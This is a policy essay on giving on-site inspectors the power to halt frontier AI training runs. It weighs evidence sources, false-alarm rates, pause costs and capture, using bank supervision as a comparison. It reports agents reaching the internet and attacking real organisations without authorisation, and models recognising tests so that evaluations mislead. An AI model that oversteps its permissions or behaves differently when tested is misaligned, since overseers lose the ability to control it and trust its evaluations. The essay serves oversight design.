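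Logs record the commands agents ran, the files they opened and the connections they made. An inspector with complete logs can establish that an agent reached the internet, even without knowing why it did. Whether the agent had permission is a question for the engineers, as it was in OpenAI's runs in May. The logs cannot show what an agent would do with an opportunity it has not yet had. They are also far too long for one person to read, so the inspector would rely on software, probably another AI model, to pick out the parts worth reading.

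Monitoring alerts can help inspectors pick out some problems. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Although specialists were running the test, it took a security alert about data traffic to reveal the problem. An inspector could respond to such an alert without understanding much about the model. But the absence of alerts is weak evidence of safety, because the monitors may not cover the behaviour that matters.

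Incident reports and staff concerns depend on what people inside the company have noticed. A report gives a dated account of a known failure, usually after the event and often in the words of those responsible for it. Concerns can surface much earlier, but many are too general to use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July for government support for tools to pace automated AI development. Their appeal is evidence of widespread worry, but it isn't evidence about any particular run. An inspector can learn far more from an engineer who points to one checkpoint and explains what is wrong with it. Restrictions on unplanned conversations with staff, like those OpenAI has placed on Apollo's evaluators, could therefore deprive an inspector of some of the best evidence available.

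### Models that recognise a test

Much of the evidence about how a model behaves comes from tests that give it a chance to misbehave, for example by sabotaging research. These tests are informative only if the model acts as it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

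Models can also become more likely to recognise tests during a single training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20 percent of cases at the start of training and 80 percent by the end. An inspector who gave the same test to successive checkpoints might see misbehaviour fall and conclude that training was making the model safer, when the model was only getting better at recognising the test.

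Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account, which says that Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo said it could not properly assess whether the model was misaligned, and gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason. An inspector with the same results would have had to decide whether the lack of a verdict was a reason to halt training.

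Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes tests of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent of those where it did not. Yet in one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that the test probably called for pouring a liquid anyway, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The two findings are compatible if the most artificial scenarios also make the danger most obvious, since models could then be both more suspicious and more cautious in those scenarios without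 the suspicion causing the caution. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated replay of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity testing. Two newer models took such actions less often, and only after stating that their environment was a simulation. They might have behaved better in a real environment. An inspector therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat more dangerous than it appears in tests.

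More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), testers scanned a model's answers and reasoning for signs of suspicion. The model running the scenario could go back and try again if the model being tested became suspicious. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 expressed no disbelief in scenarios designed to tempt it into sabotaging research. But Li and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

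Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a method from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An inspector with an employee's access could request that experiment on last night's checkpoint, which an official in Washington with a summary of the results could not do. This is probably the best technical argument for putting someone on site, though the inspector would still need the skill to run the experiment, or colleagues who had it.

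### A limit for gas and none for models

A mine inspector has an easier task when the danger is gas. Federal rules for underground coal mines require the operator to cut power to equipment in a working area when methane reaches 1 percent of the air, and to withdraw almost everyone at 1.5 percent. Methane can explode at about 5 percent. The inspector does not need to know the mine as well as its engineers do, because methane behaves the same way in every mine and the limits leave a margin for error. An operator who disagrees can take another reading.

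AI has no equivalent threshold. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers, summarised a series of workshops held in about 2023 and judged it too early to write specific tests into law, because experts had not agreed on which tests to use. Researchers have since built many more tests, but nobody can say what score on a test of deception would signal danger the way a reading of 5 percent methane does.

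Dangerous skills are easier for an inspector to judge than hidden aims. A rule could require a pause when a checkpoint takes over a practice computer network without human help, and an inspector could check whether it had. The threshold would be a policy choice, since a model slightly below it might be nearly as dangerous, but the inspector and the engineers would both know what required a pause.

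### The expertise gap

Government has few people who could do this work. The Commerce Department's testing office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it tiny and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the office's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI is a more encouraging example. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has since tested the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

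Permanent inspection would need more staff than occasional testing. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people. Covering five developers would take about 25, not counting staff to run tests or check the inspectors' conclusions.

Inspectors with the necessary skill would be hard to hire because, as Wills warns, developers have a large advantage in expertise and pay. Financial examiners, perhaps the closest existing profession, earned a median of about $80,000 in the United States in 2018, according to *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024). Leading AI developers pay experienced engineers several times that. But Wills says an agency can offer public service and the authority to make decisions. If so, the power to halt runs might help with recruitment, since a good engineer may prefer a job with that power to one limited to giving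 written advice.

Without enough skilled staff, inspectors would depend on the developer's own tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. An inspector who can only read those results would struggle to notice what the company forgot to test.

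Continuous access would narrow the gap. An inspector who follows the same company for a year learns which alerts are routine, which teams cut corners and whom to ask about a strange result. Bank supervision provides some evidence that presence matters. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied 25,245 examinations of US bank holding companies and found that public information predicted 70 to 80 percent of the variation in examiners' ratings. Ratings differed more from the predictions when examiners worked on site or nearby, and these differences helped predict how banks later behaved. The on-site effect averaged only 0.027 of a rating grade. But it was concentrated among privately held banks, about which outsiders know less, and frontier developers are at least as opaque as those banks.

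One inspector would not have to know everything. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. An AI inspector could similarly rely on specialists to interpret the tests while holding the power to stop a run.

An inspector would also need less expertise if the job were limited to checking agreed conditions. The developer might have promised to keep agents off the internet, finish certain tests before starting reinforcement learning, and leave its monitors running. An inspector can check all three without deciding whether the model is safe.

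A guest essay in AI Frontiers on how the United States and China could verify a slowdown takes this argument furthest. Companies already save logs of experiments and computing jobs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. The essay argues that resident auditors with read-only access to these records would find an unapproved training run very hard to miss.

That is convincing for a large secret run, which would need thousands of chips and many people. It is less convincing for misbehaviour inside an approved run, such as the agents' messages that OpenAI took two months to understand. The essay would also have inspectors examine the largest computing jobs and decide which count as research into new capabilities, a classification that a developer's engineers could easily dispute. Its auditors could watch but not operate anything, so the argument supports giving inspectors access more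 than the authority to stop a run.

Conditions agreed in advance also cover only the dangers people foresaw, and the engineers whose work they restrict would probably help write them. A person still has to judge ambiguous evidence of any other danger.

If an inspector cannot judge a training run as well as the engineers, the Secretary of Commerce probably cannot either. The engineers may know more than both, but they work for the developer, and none of the proposals would give them public authority to stop the run. The choice is therefore between the inspector and a senior official who knows less about the run and would probably begin by asking the inspector. A Secretary can consult specialists from several agencies, which may well improve the decision, but an agency could arrange the same consultation for an inspector.

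### How often a warning would be right

If dangerous weeks were rare, most of the warnings from even a skilled inspector with a good test would be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a run is dangerous in 1 week out of 1,000, and that the inspector's test catches 90 percent of dangerous weeks and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 weeks, 10 are dangerous. The test flags 9 of those, along with about 200 of the 9,990 safe weeks, so 9 of about 209 flags are right, or about 4.3 percent.

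An engineer or a Secretary using the same test would do no better, because the problem arises from how rare the danger is. A figure of 4.3 percent is certainly enough to justify asking questions, but whether it justifies a halt depends on the losses the halt would cause.

At these rates, inspectors would also find it hard to learn from experience. Someone who watched training runs continuously for ten years would raise about ten false flags and would probably never see a dangerous week.

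A second reviewer can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second reviewer checks each flagged week with an equally accurate test, and the run stops only when both agree, then all but about 4 of the 200 safe weeks that were flagged will be cleared, provided the two reviewers' errors are independent. A joint flag is then right about 67 percent of the time. But the share of dangerous weeks missed rises from 10 percent to 19 percent, because the run continues if either reviewer misses the danger.

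The benefit mostly disappears if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the inspector. The table covers the same 10,000 weeks. In the third row, the reviewer still confirms nine in ten of the inspector's correct flags but also confirms half of the false ones.

| Who must flag the week | Dangerous weeks flagged, of 10 | Safe weeks flagged, of 9,990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
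| Inspector alone | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Inspector and an independent reviewer | 8.1 | 4 | 67% |
| Inspector and a reviewer who repeats half the false flags | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Inspector and a reviewer who always agrees | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |

Real reviewers would often be closer to the third row than to the second. They might read the same developer's summary as the inspector, or rely on the same test, which the model had learned to recognise. A duty official who hears the inspector's alarm at night is hardly independent either. An agency could make reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence and by withholding the inspector's conclusion until they had reached their own. For example, if the inspector had relied on the model's behaviour, the reviewer could examine its internal activity.

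A good trigger also makes the inspector's flags more accurate. Suppose 1 in 20 of the weeks when agents reach the internet without permission is dangerous. If the inspector applied the same test only in weeks with such access, about 70 percent of flags would be right, even without a second opinion. A second signature is therefore worth more when a flag is based on a vague suspicion than when it is based on a listed event.

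### How much inspectors differ

In the example, every inspector uses the same test in the same way. Real inspectors use their own judgement, and research from other fields suggests that this improves some decisions and worsens others.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly better, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

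The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about which plants polluted most. Its staff focused on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. An AI inspector should probably be similarly free to choose which checkpoints and logs to examine. But the experiment was about where inspectors looked, so it provides little evidence on whether they should be able to decide alone to shut something down.

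The banking study by Agarwal and colleagues bears more directly on that decision. They analysed 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Regulators rotated these examiners among the banks in a region, so strict examiners should not have received systematically worse banks than lenient ones. Examiners rated banks from 1, the best, to 5, and a rating of 3 or worse brought much closer supervision. They estimated that at each examination, a healthy bank that would otherwise have received a 2 had a 4.2 percent chance of receiving a 3 or worse because of which examiner it drew. Another 5 percent of such banks received a 1, and so too little scrutiny.

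A developer's treatment might similarly depend on which inspector it gets. The study leaves out the largest banks, which most resemble frontier developers, because their examiners do not rotate regularly. But bank examiners work from standard measures of capital and bad loans, and AI inspectors would have much less to keep their judgements consistent.

Examiners disagreed partly because they based about half of a bank's overall rating on the quality of its management, which is largely a matter of opinion. They also weighed objective measures differently. Two AI inspectors might likewise agree that a model had cheated on a test and that its monitors were working, yet disagree about which fact mattered more.

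Removing judgement altogether would be a mistake, because bank examiners predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on banks' financial figures. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners had rated it unsatisfactory overall because of its management, while rating everything else as fair. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. However, AI inspectors would start with almost no failures to learn from, whereas bank supervisors have had many.

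Moderate limits on discretion worked better. Agarwal and colleagues found that the examiners who departed furthest from the expected ratings predicted no better than the others. A reweighted combination of the examiners' component ratings also predicted changes in loan performance better than the overall ratings they gave. An AI agency could likewise have inspectors judge each signal separately, then combine their judgements under a published rule.

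Consistent inspectors can still all be wrong in the same direction. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that bank examiners as a group were most lenient during the global financial crisis, strictest in 2014 after Congress tightened banking law, and lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. A second inspector from the same agency would probably drift the same way, so the agency would sometimes need outside reviewers to check flagged runs and a sample of unflagged ones.

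## What a pause costs and when it is worth paying

A warning that is correct about 4 percent of the time can justify a halt only if halting costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Almost all of the cost depends on how long the run stays stopped. Engineers already stop and restart large runs many times a day.

### Broken chips and lost work

Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for Meta's 100,000-chip cluster at one failure every 18 minutes.

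In an ordinary run, all the chips advance together, so one failure stops them all until the system loads the last checkpoint. At 100,000 chips, restarting took up to ten minutes, which left only 8 minutes in every 18 for training. Meta's engineers then divided the cluster into groups so that most groups could keep training while one recovered. This raised the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 percent.

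An abrupt stop destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Meta's software saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a stop loses at most about 33 minutes of training and about half that on average. Smaller operators can lose more. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 crashed runs on a 504-chip cluster, where checkpoints were about 2.2 hours apart, and found an average loss of 0.98 hours.

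A three-day hold is much longer than a ten-minute restart, but it is comparable to the delays developers already tolerate. Salpekar and colleagues report that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips lost 3 to 5 percent of its time to failures. Over a 90-day run, that would be 2.7 to 4.5 days. Some faults also take days to explain. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven faulty machines, and the investigations lasted from several hours to multiple days.

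Reinforcement learning is messier to interrupt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 512-chip design in which some machines generate the model's attempts at a task, others score them, and a third group adjusts the parameters. The generating machines keep no saved state and restart in under a minute, but any task they were working on presumably has to begin again. Little work is lost if tasks take seconds, but much more is lost if hundreds of agents have each spent several hours working on a piece of software. Besides the model's parameters, the checkpoint has to restore details such as the random-number settings and the run's place in its stored attempts. No checkpoint can restore an outside website or computer that the agents were using, so engineers may have to rebuild part of the task.

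The same design keeps only the last three checkpoints, saved five to ten minutes apart, and deletes the rest. Frontier developers probably keep more. If a developer kept only three, a checkpoint from an hour before the alarm would be deleted before a hold could protect it.

### Working out the break-even point

Renting 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour costs $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. Whether it is worth leaving them idle depends on a simple comparison. A stop pays if

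probability of harm × size of the harm × share of it the stop would avert > cost of the stop

Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion and a stop would avert half of it, or $500 million. A three-day hold costs $18 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 3.6 percent. A 45-day order costs $270 million, so the probability must be above 54 percent. A 90-day order costs $540 million, which is more than it would save even if the harm were certain.

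Current prices are slightly higher. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a rental price of $2.82 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that price, 100,000 idle chips cost about $6.8 million a day. An abrupt stop and restart would waste roughly half an hour, which costs only about $125,000.

Clusters have also grown. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center operating in May 2026 had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, and that the record doubles every seven months. Idling the whole data center would cost about $51 million a day. A rough check using electricity gives a similar figure. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can draw about 1,037 megawatts, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of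 Nvidia's newest chips, so a site of that size could hold about 500,000 of them. At $3.68 an hour each, the April price of the slightly older B200, they would cost about $44 million a day.

Both figures are best read as upper limits for one run because, as Epoch AI cautions, a data center can handle many jobs at once. The table shows how likely harm must be for a stop to be worth its cost, using the $2.82 price and still assuming that the stop averts half the harm.

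| Size of the harm | Chips idle | 3-day hold | 45-day order | 90-day order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100,000 | 4.1% | 61% | Never pays |
| $1 billion | 760,000 | 31% | Never pays | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.4% | 6.1% | 12% |
| $10 billion | 760,000 | 3.1% | 46% | 93% |
| $100 billion | 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| $100 billion | 760,000 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 9.3% |

The 90-day order is worth its cost only if it prevents harm of more than about $1.2 billion with 100,000 chips idle, or $9.3 billion with 760,000, even when the harm would otherwise be certain. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a catastrophic risk are lower, at $1 billion in damage or fifty casualties. If a regulator valued each life at $10 million, fifty deaths would count as only $500 million. A Secretary could therefore lawfully issue an order that cost far more than it was likely to save.

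### Why a longer stop needs more evidence

The cost of a stop rises in proportion to its length, so an inspector's flag must be fifteen times as likely to be right to justify a 45-day order as to justify a three-day hold. A flag that is right 4.3 percent of the time would barely justify a three-day hold on 100,000 chips to prevent a $1 billion harm, and would fall far short of justifying a 45-day order.

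This assumes that every stop averts half the harm, which probably overstates the benefit of a short one. Three days help only if someone uses them to find the fault or decide on a longer halt. If the three-day hold averted only a tenth of a $1 billion harm, it would be justified at a 20 percent probability of harm, and the 45-day order would require a probability only three times as high. Longer stops would still require stronger evidence, but the difference would be smaller.

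A hold also gives investigators time to learn whether the danger is real. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a run will cause a $10 billion harm, and that a 45-day halt would avert half of that harm. The halt would save an expected $250 million but cost about $305 million, so it isn't worth ordering. Now suppose that three days of investigation would settle most of the doubt. In thirteen cases out of fourteen, the engineers find an innocent explanation and the run resumes. In the fourteenth, the probability of harm rises to 70 percent and leaders order the 45-day halt. The average cost falls to about $42 million, because the developer usually loses only three days, and the expected saving is still $250 million.

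This is a strong argument for letting someone impose a short hold on modest evidence, though a duty official could do it rather than an inspector. The argument depends on investigators being able to learn something useful in three days. If they usually couldn't, as with the OpenAI agents' messages that went unexplained for two months, the hold would mostly add expense.

When leaders decide whether to extend a hold, they should ignore the $20 million already gone and weigh the cost of the next period against what they now know. The FRONTIER Act supports this approach by requiring a new finding for each renewal, but its provisional order is a poor fit because a Secretary could impose a hold of up to 45 days based on a preliminary view. A Secretary who wanted to keep the cost in proportion to the evidence would make the first order much shorter.

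### Costs and harms outside the sum

This calculation assumes the chips are useless during a halt, but a developer ordered to stop one run could usually use them for something else. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips had sold out and that some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. The market later loosened, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some had overcommitted. If a developer recovered 80 percent of the chips' value, for example by using them to answer customers' queries, a three-day hold would break even with a 0.8 percent chance of preventing a $1 billion harm. The 90-day order, which could not break even when the chips were assumed to be useless, would do so with a 24 percent chance. A developer would probably recover less during a short hold, because moving work onto a training cluster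 takes time.

A late release could cost more than idle chips. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue in the spring at over $25 billion, or about $68 million a day, nearly triple the figure a quarter earlier. If a late model cost such a company a tenth of its sales, the daily loss would be about the same as from idling 100,000 chips. A three-day hold might not delay a release if the schedule had some slack, but a 45-day order almost certainly would.

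The developer would count all those lost sales as a cost, but the government should not. A customer who turns to another company still gets a model, and the other company gets the money. The public loses the benefit of having the better model sooner. That loss could be large if the model would have helped to cure a disease, and small if it was slightly better at writing emails.

Rivals gain little from a three-day pause, but a 90-day order could wipe out a three-month lead. The public would have reason to care if the company that took over was less careful, because the halt would have moved the danger to that company. An inspector who knows only one developer is badly placed to judge this risk, so whoever decides whether to extend a hold should weigh it.

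If a halt lowers the developer's share price, adding that fall to the lost sales would count the same loss twice, because the price already reflects the profits investors expect. Even a small fall can make a halt look ruinous. One percent of the value of a $1 trillion company is $10 billion, which is what it would cost to leave 100,000 chips idle for four years. If the model was dangerous, investors would also have learned about it eventually, perhaps in a worse way.

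The formula stops being useful when the possible harm is enormous. For a harm of $10 trillion, a 90-day halt of 100,000 chips is worth its cost if the probability is above about 0.01 percent. Nobody can tell a 0.01 percent chance of losing control of a model from a 0.001 percent chance, so almost any suspicion would justify almost any halt. Ignoring such harms because nobody can price them would be worse. Legislators can avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance which events or test results are serious enough to require a halt.

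A law that required inspectors to establish only that a listed event had happened would also help them, because the legislators who wrote the list would already have weighed the cost of a halt. Halting 100,000 chips for three days would cost $20 million, probably more than an inspector would earn in their whole career, and the engineers whose work had stopped would be sitting at nearby desks. An inspector in that position might wait for certainty even when a 5 percent chance of harm was enough to justify a halt.

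### Waiting until training is over

An alternative is to let training finish and block the model before anyone uses it. By then the developer is using its chips for other work, so a halt leaves none idle. Testers can examine the finished model instead of guessing how a checkpoint will turn out, and a model that nobody runs cannot attack anything. On this view, training is mostly an expensive calculation, and the danger begins when the company uses the model.

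Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines such a system at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. The government doesn't license training runs and asks only "whether a finished model can be used". Models are evaluated before internal use and again before public release. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice of internal use, and government testers have 30 days to finish unless they can justify an extension. In the story, the testers find that a new model has crossed a threshold for hacking skill, though Unicorn's own tests had placed it just below. Unicorn has seven days to respond, and meanwhile its published safety framework keeps the model out of internal use. The two sides settle the matter within a few weeks. The emergency order from the group's blueprint remains available, so even this system does not rely on deployment rules alone.

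OpenAI would give the government less power. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing before public release, but the testers' role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If they missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI accepts that tests triggered by deployment may not give governments enough visibility, and it wants regular outside assessments that also cover highly capable models in internal use.

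Delaying a release to check a finished model also costs money. A company with $25 billion in annual revenue would lose about $205 million if a 30-day delay cut its sales by a tenth during those 30 days, which is roughly what it costs to idle 100,000 chips for a month. A fixed timetable lets the company plan around much of that delay, which it cannot do with an emergency halt.

Harm can occur before a model is finished. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training, and they broke into Hugging Face during the kind of test that a deployment rule would require. Someone could also steal a checkpoint at any time during the run.

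A rule on internal use could bar engineers from working with unfinished checkpoints without pausing the training run. But it would not cover agents that act on other machines during reinforcement learning, and those actions are not safer than the same actions after release just because they happen during training.

The argument for waiting is therefore convincing for most of pretraining, when the model only predicts text and the main danger is that someone steals it, but much weaker once agents have tools. Legislators could reasonably leave pretraining alone, require a check before the developer gives the model tools or uses it internally, and keep an emergency power to stop reinforcement learning.

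Waiting can also waste money. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $609 million. If tests halfway through showed that the developer could never use the model safely, stopping the run then would save about $300 million. A company that had paid for the whole run would also fight harder for permission to use the model.

### Paying for wrongful stops

Some holds will stop runs that were not dangerous, and someone has to bear the cost. The simplest rule leaves it with the developer, which profits from the run and has the most control over whether its agents give cause for alarm. A $20 million hold is less than 0.1% of $25 billion in annual revenue, so the largest companies could treat an occasional one as an ordinary business expense, but a smaller developer might not survive a 45-day order.

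There is still a case for public compensation, because a hold protects everyone and an agency that never pays for a developer's lost time may be careless with it. But if the money came from the agency's own budget, compensation would push inspectors towards doing nothing. One three-day hold would cost the agency $20 million, a year's pay for a hundred staff at $200,000 each, and managers would soon let inspectors know that holds were unwelcome. The agency would receive no similar bill if an inspector failed to halt a dangerous run, because the victims would bear that loss.

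A separate fund would weaken that pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues already want laboratories to pay for their supervisors through a common pool, which could also cover the cost of holds. At the error rates used earlier, an inspector watching one developer's runs would raise about one false alarm a year. For five developers with 100,000 chips each, three-day holds would cost the pool about $100 million a year. Companies of this size could afford that, although the bill would be several times larger if each hold idled an entire data center.

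A developer that was fully compensated for a hold would have less reason to keep its monitors working or to explain a strange result quickly. The fund could instead pay half the rental value of the idle chips and nothing for lost sales, which a company could easily exaggerate. It could also refuse to pay when the developer had caused the hold, for example by switching off a monitor or letting an agent onto the internet without permission.

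Someone would still have to decide which stops were wrongful, and often no one will know. It would be a mistake to pay only when leaders lift a hold, because they could then save the fund money by confirming it. For short holds based on ambiguous evidence, the fund could pay automatically, so the inspector would not have to fear that a payment implied a mistake. A three-day hold on 100,000 chips would cost the fund about $10 million. A 90-day order would cost about $300 million at the same rate, so for long orders it would be reasonable to require the developer to show an independent reviewer that the evidence never justified the halt.

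## Capture by the developer and misuse by the inspector

If one inspector's decision can cost a developer $20 million, the developer has good reason to keep that inspector friendly. Capture happens when an inspector or agency comes to serve the firm it oversees, because of money, career prospects or a shared outlook. An inspector can also misuse the power to halt training by stopping a run, or threatening to, for reasons unrelated to danger. Preventing both is difficult because many rules that make this power harder to abuse also make it easier for a developer to block.

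### Future jobs

Some bank examiners work inside a single bank, much as an embedded inspector would work inside one developer. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, assessed how well an American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), guarded against capture. From 2015 to 2017, 86 employees told the OCC that they were leaving for a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had learned of the job through personal connections or from bank officials who approached them, some as senior as the chief executive.

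When an OCC employee joins a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to review their work for signs of favouritism. Only one of the 16 reviews in that period noted a possible ethics violation. But OCC policy also told examiners to delete drafts and any papers that did not support their final conclusions. An examiner who wanted to please a future employer would probably leave a criticism out, and a reviewer could easily miss the omission once the drafts and unsupportive papers had been deleted.

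Giving inspectors the authority to halt a run gives the developer more reason to win them over, but only where agency leaders would have ignored or rejected an inspector's warning. If leaders always ordered a halt when warned, the developer would gain as much from an inspector without this authority who kept quiet as from one who had it and never used it.

Giving the decision to leaders moves much of the lobbying to them. Bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to OCC executives. Six of the 69 staff GAO interviewed said some executives then dealt with the bank themselves and might not tell the examiners. The OCC did not require executives to record these conversations. In two of the three examinations whose files GAO checked, examiners had proposed formal criticisms that did not appear in the final letter, and the files did not explain the decision to drop them.

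Three examinations are too few to show how common this is, and removing weak criticisms is part of a superior's job. Still, winning over a Secretary protects every run in the country, whereas winning over an inspector protects only one developer's runs.

### Shared outlook and dependence on the firm

An inspector can favour a firm without expecting anything in return. After a year beside the same engineers, an inspector might sincerely believe that their company is more careful than its competitors and that a halt would let a worse one take the lead. According to GAO, international reviewers whom the OCC commissioned in 2013 warned that examiners may "get stale" and grow too familiar with a bank's middle managers.

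Agency leaders have less daily contact with the firm, which is an advantage of leaving the decision with them, but they can still be captured. The OCC's vision statement included the goal of keeping the banks it supervised able to compete with other financial companies until those reviewers questioned it. An official who regards American leadership in AI as part of the job could easily take a similar view of developers.

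The authority to halt training runs could make an inspector more independent. An evaluator who is at a company by invitation has to worry about whether the company will renew it. Leicht argues that capture is a much bigger problem while laboratories can choose whether to admit evaluators, and expects evaluators to confront developers more readily once government requires their presence. The power to halt runs might make them more confident still. But using it would strain relations with people the inspector sees every day, and an inspector who valued those relationships might hesitate.

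The inspector also depends on the firm for information. Engineers decide which anomalies to mention, and managers can answer a friendly inspector quickly but send a difficult one's questions through lawyers. Stop authority helps because an inspector who can halt a run when the developer withholds logs has less need to stay on good terms with the firm. But engineers may confide less in someone who could halt their project. Leaders depend on the firm at least as much, since they hear the inspector's summary and then the objections of the company's executives.

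### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

It is hard to tell from outside whether an examiner has been captured or is being patient. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. In a review published the next month, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed its own supervisors as well as the bank's managers. It reported that supervisors had issued 54 formal findings since 2019 and that 31 findings were still open at the end of 2022. In November 2021, supervisors had identified weaknesses in the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency. The bank had only partly corrected them when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

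Despite these findings, supervisors did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022, as the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, pointed out. That month they told the bank they planned to take informal enforcement action. They were still finalising it when the bank failed seven months later, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review says supervisors responded slowly partly because they emphasised consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. Policy had also shifted towards reducing the burden on firms and requiring more proof from supervisors, which made staff reluctant to escalate. Supervisors who expect their superiors to demand more proof will keep collecting it, even if nobody at the bank has bribed or charmed them.

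Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that formal authority may not be enough. According to the Federal Reserve's review, as quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, regional supervisors already had delegated authority to set the bank's ratings, but in practice they sought approval or consensus from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. An AI inspector who expected trouble for acting alone might also seek approval before halting a training run. Telling the Board did not lead to a quick rescue either. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions a meeting with the Board on 14 February 2023, less than a month before the bank failed, that covered the effects of rising interest rates and referred specifically to the bank.

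According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), however, examiners already had considerable powers but focused on things other than the core financial risks, so tougher supervision alone would not have helped. The Federal Reserve's admission that supervisors missed some key issues gives this view some support. An AI inspector with every legal power would be just as ineffective if they studied the wrong part of a training run.

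Examiners have hesitated at other banks too. According to the Federal Reserve, the inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures in 2011 and found that many examiners had identified key risks but had not acted on them forcefully or soon enough. Because such reviews start with banks that failed, they show that examiners sometimes wait too long, but not how often earlier pressure saved a bank.

Credit Suisse, which also collapsed in March 2023, received even more attention from its regulator, the Swiss agency FINMA. FINMA (2023) reported that since 2012 it had carried out 43 preliminary investigations of the bank and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against it. From 2018 to 2022 it conducted 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high or critical risks. FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers and asked for new ones, including the power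 to impose fines.

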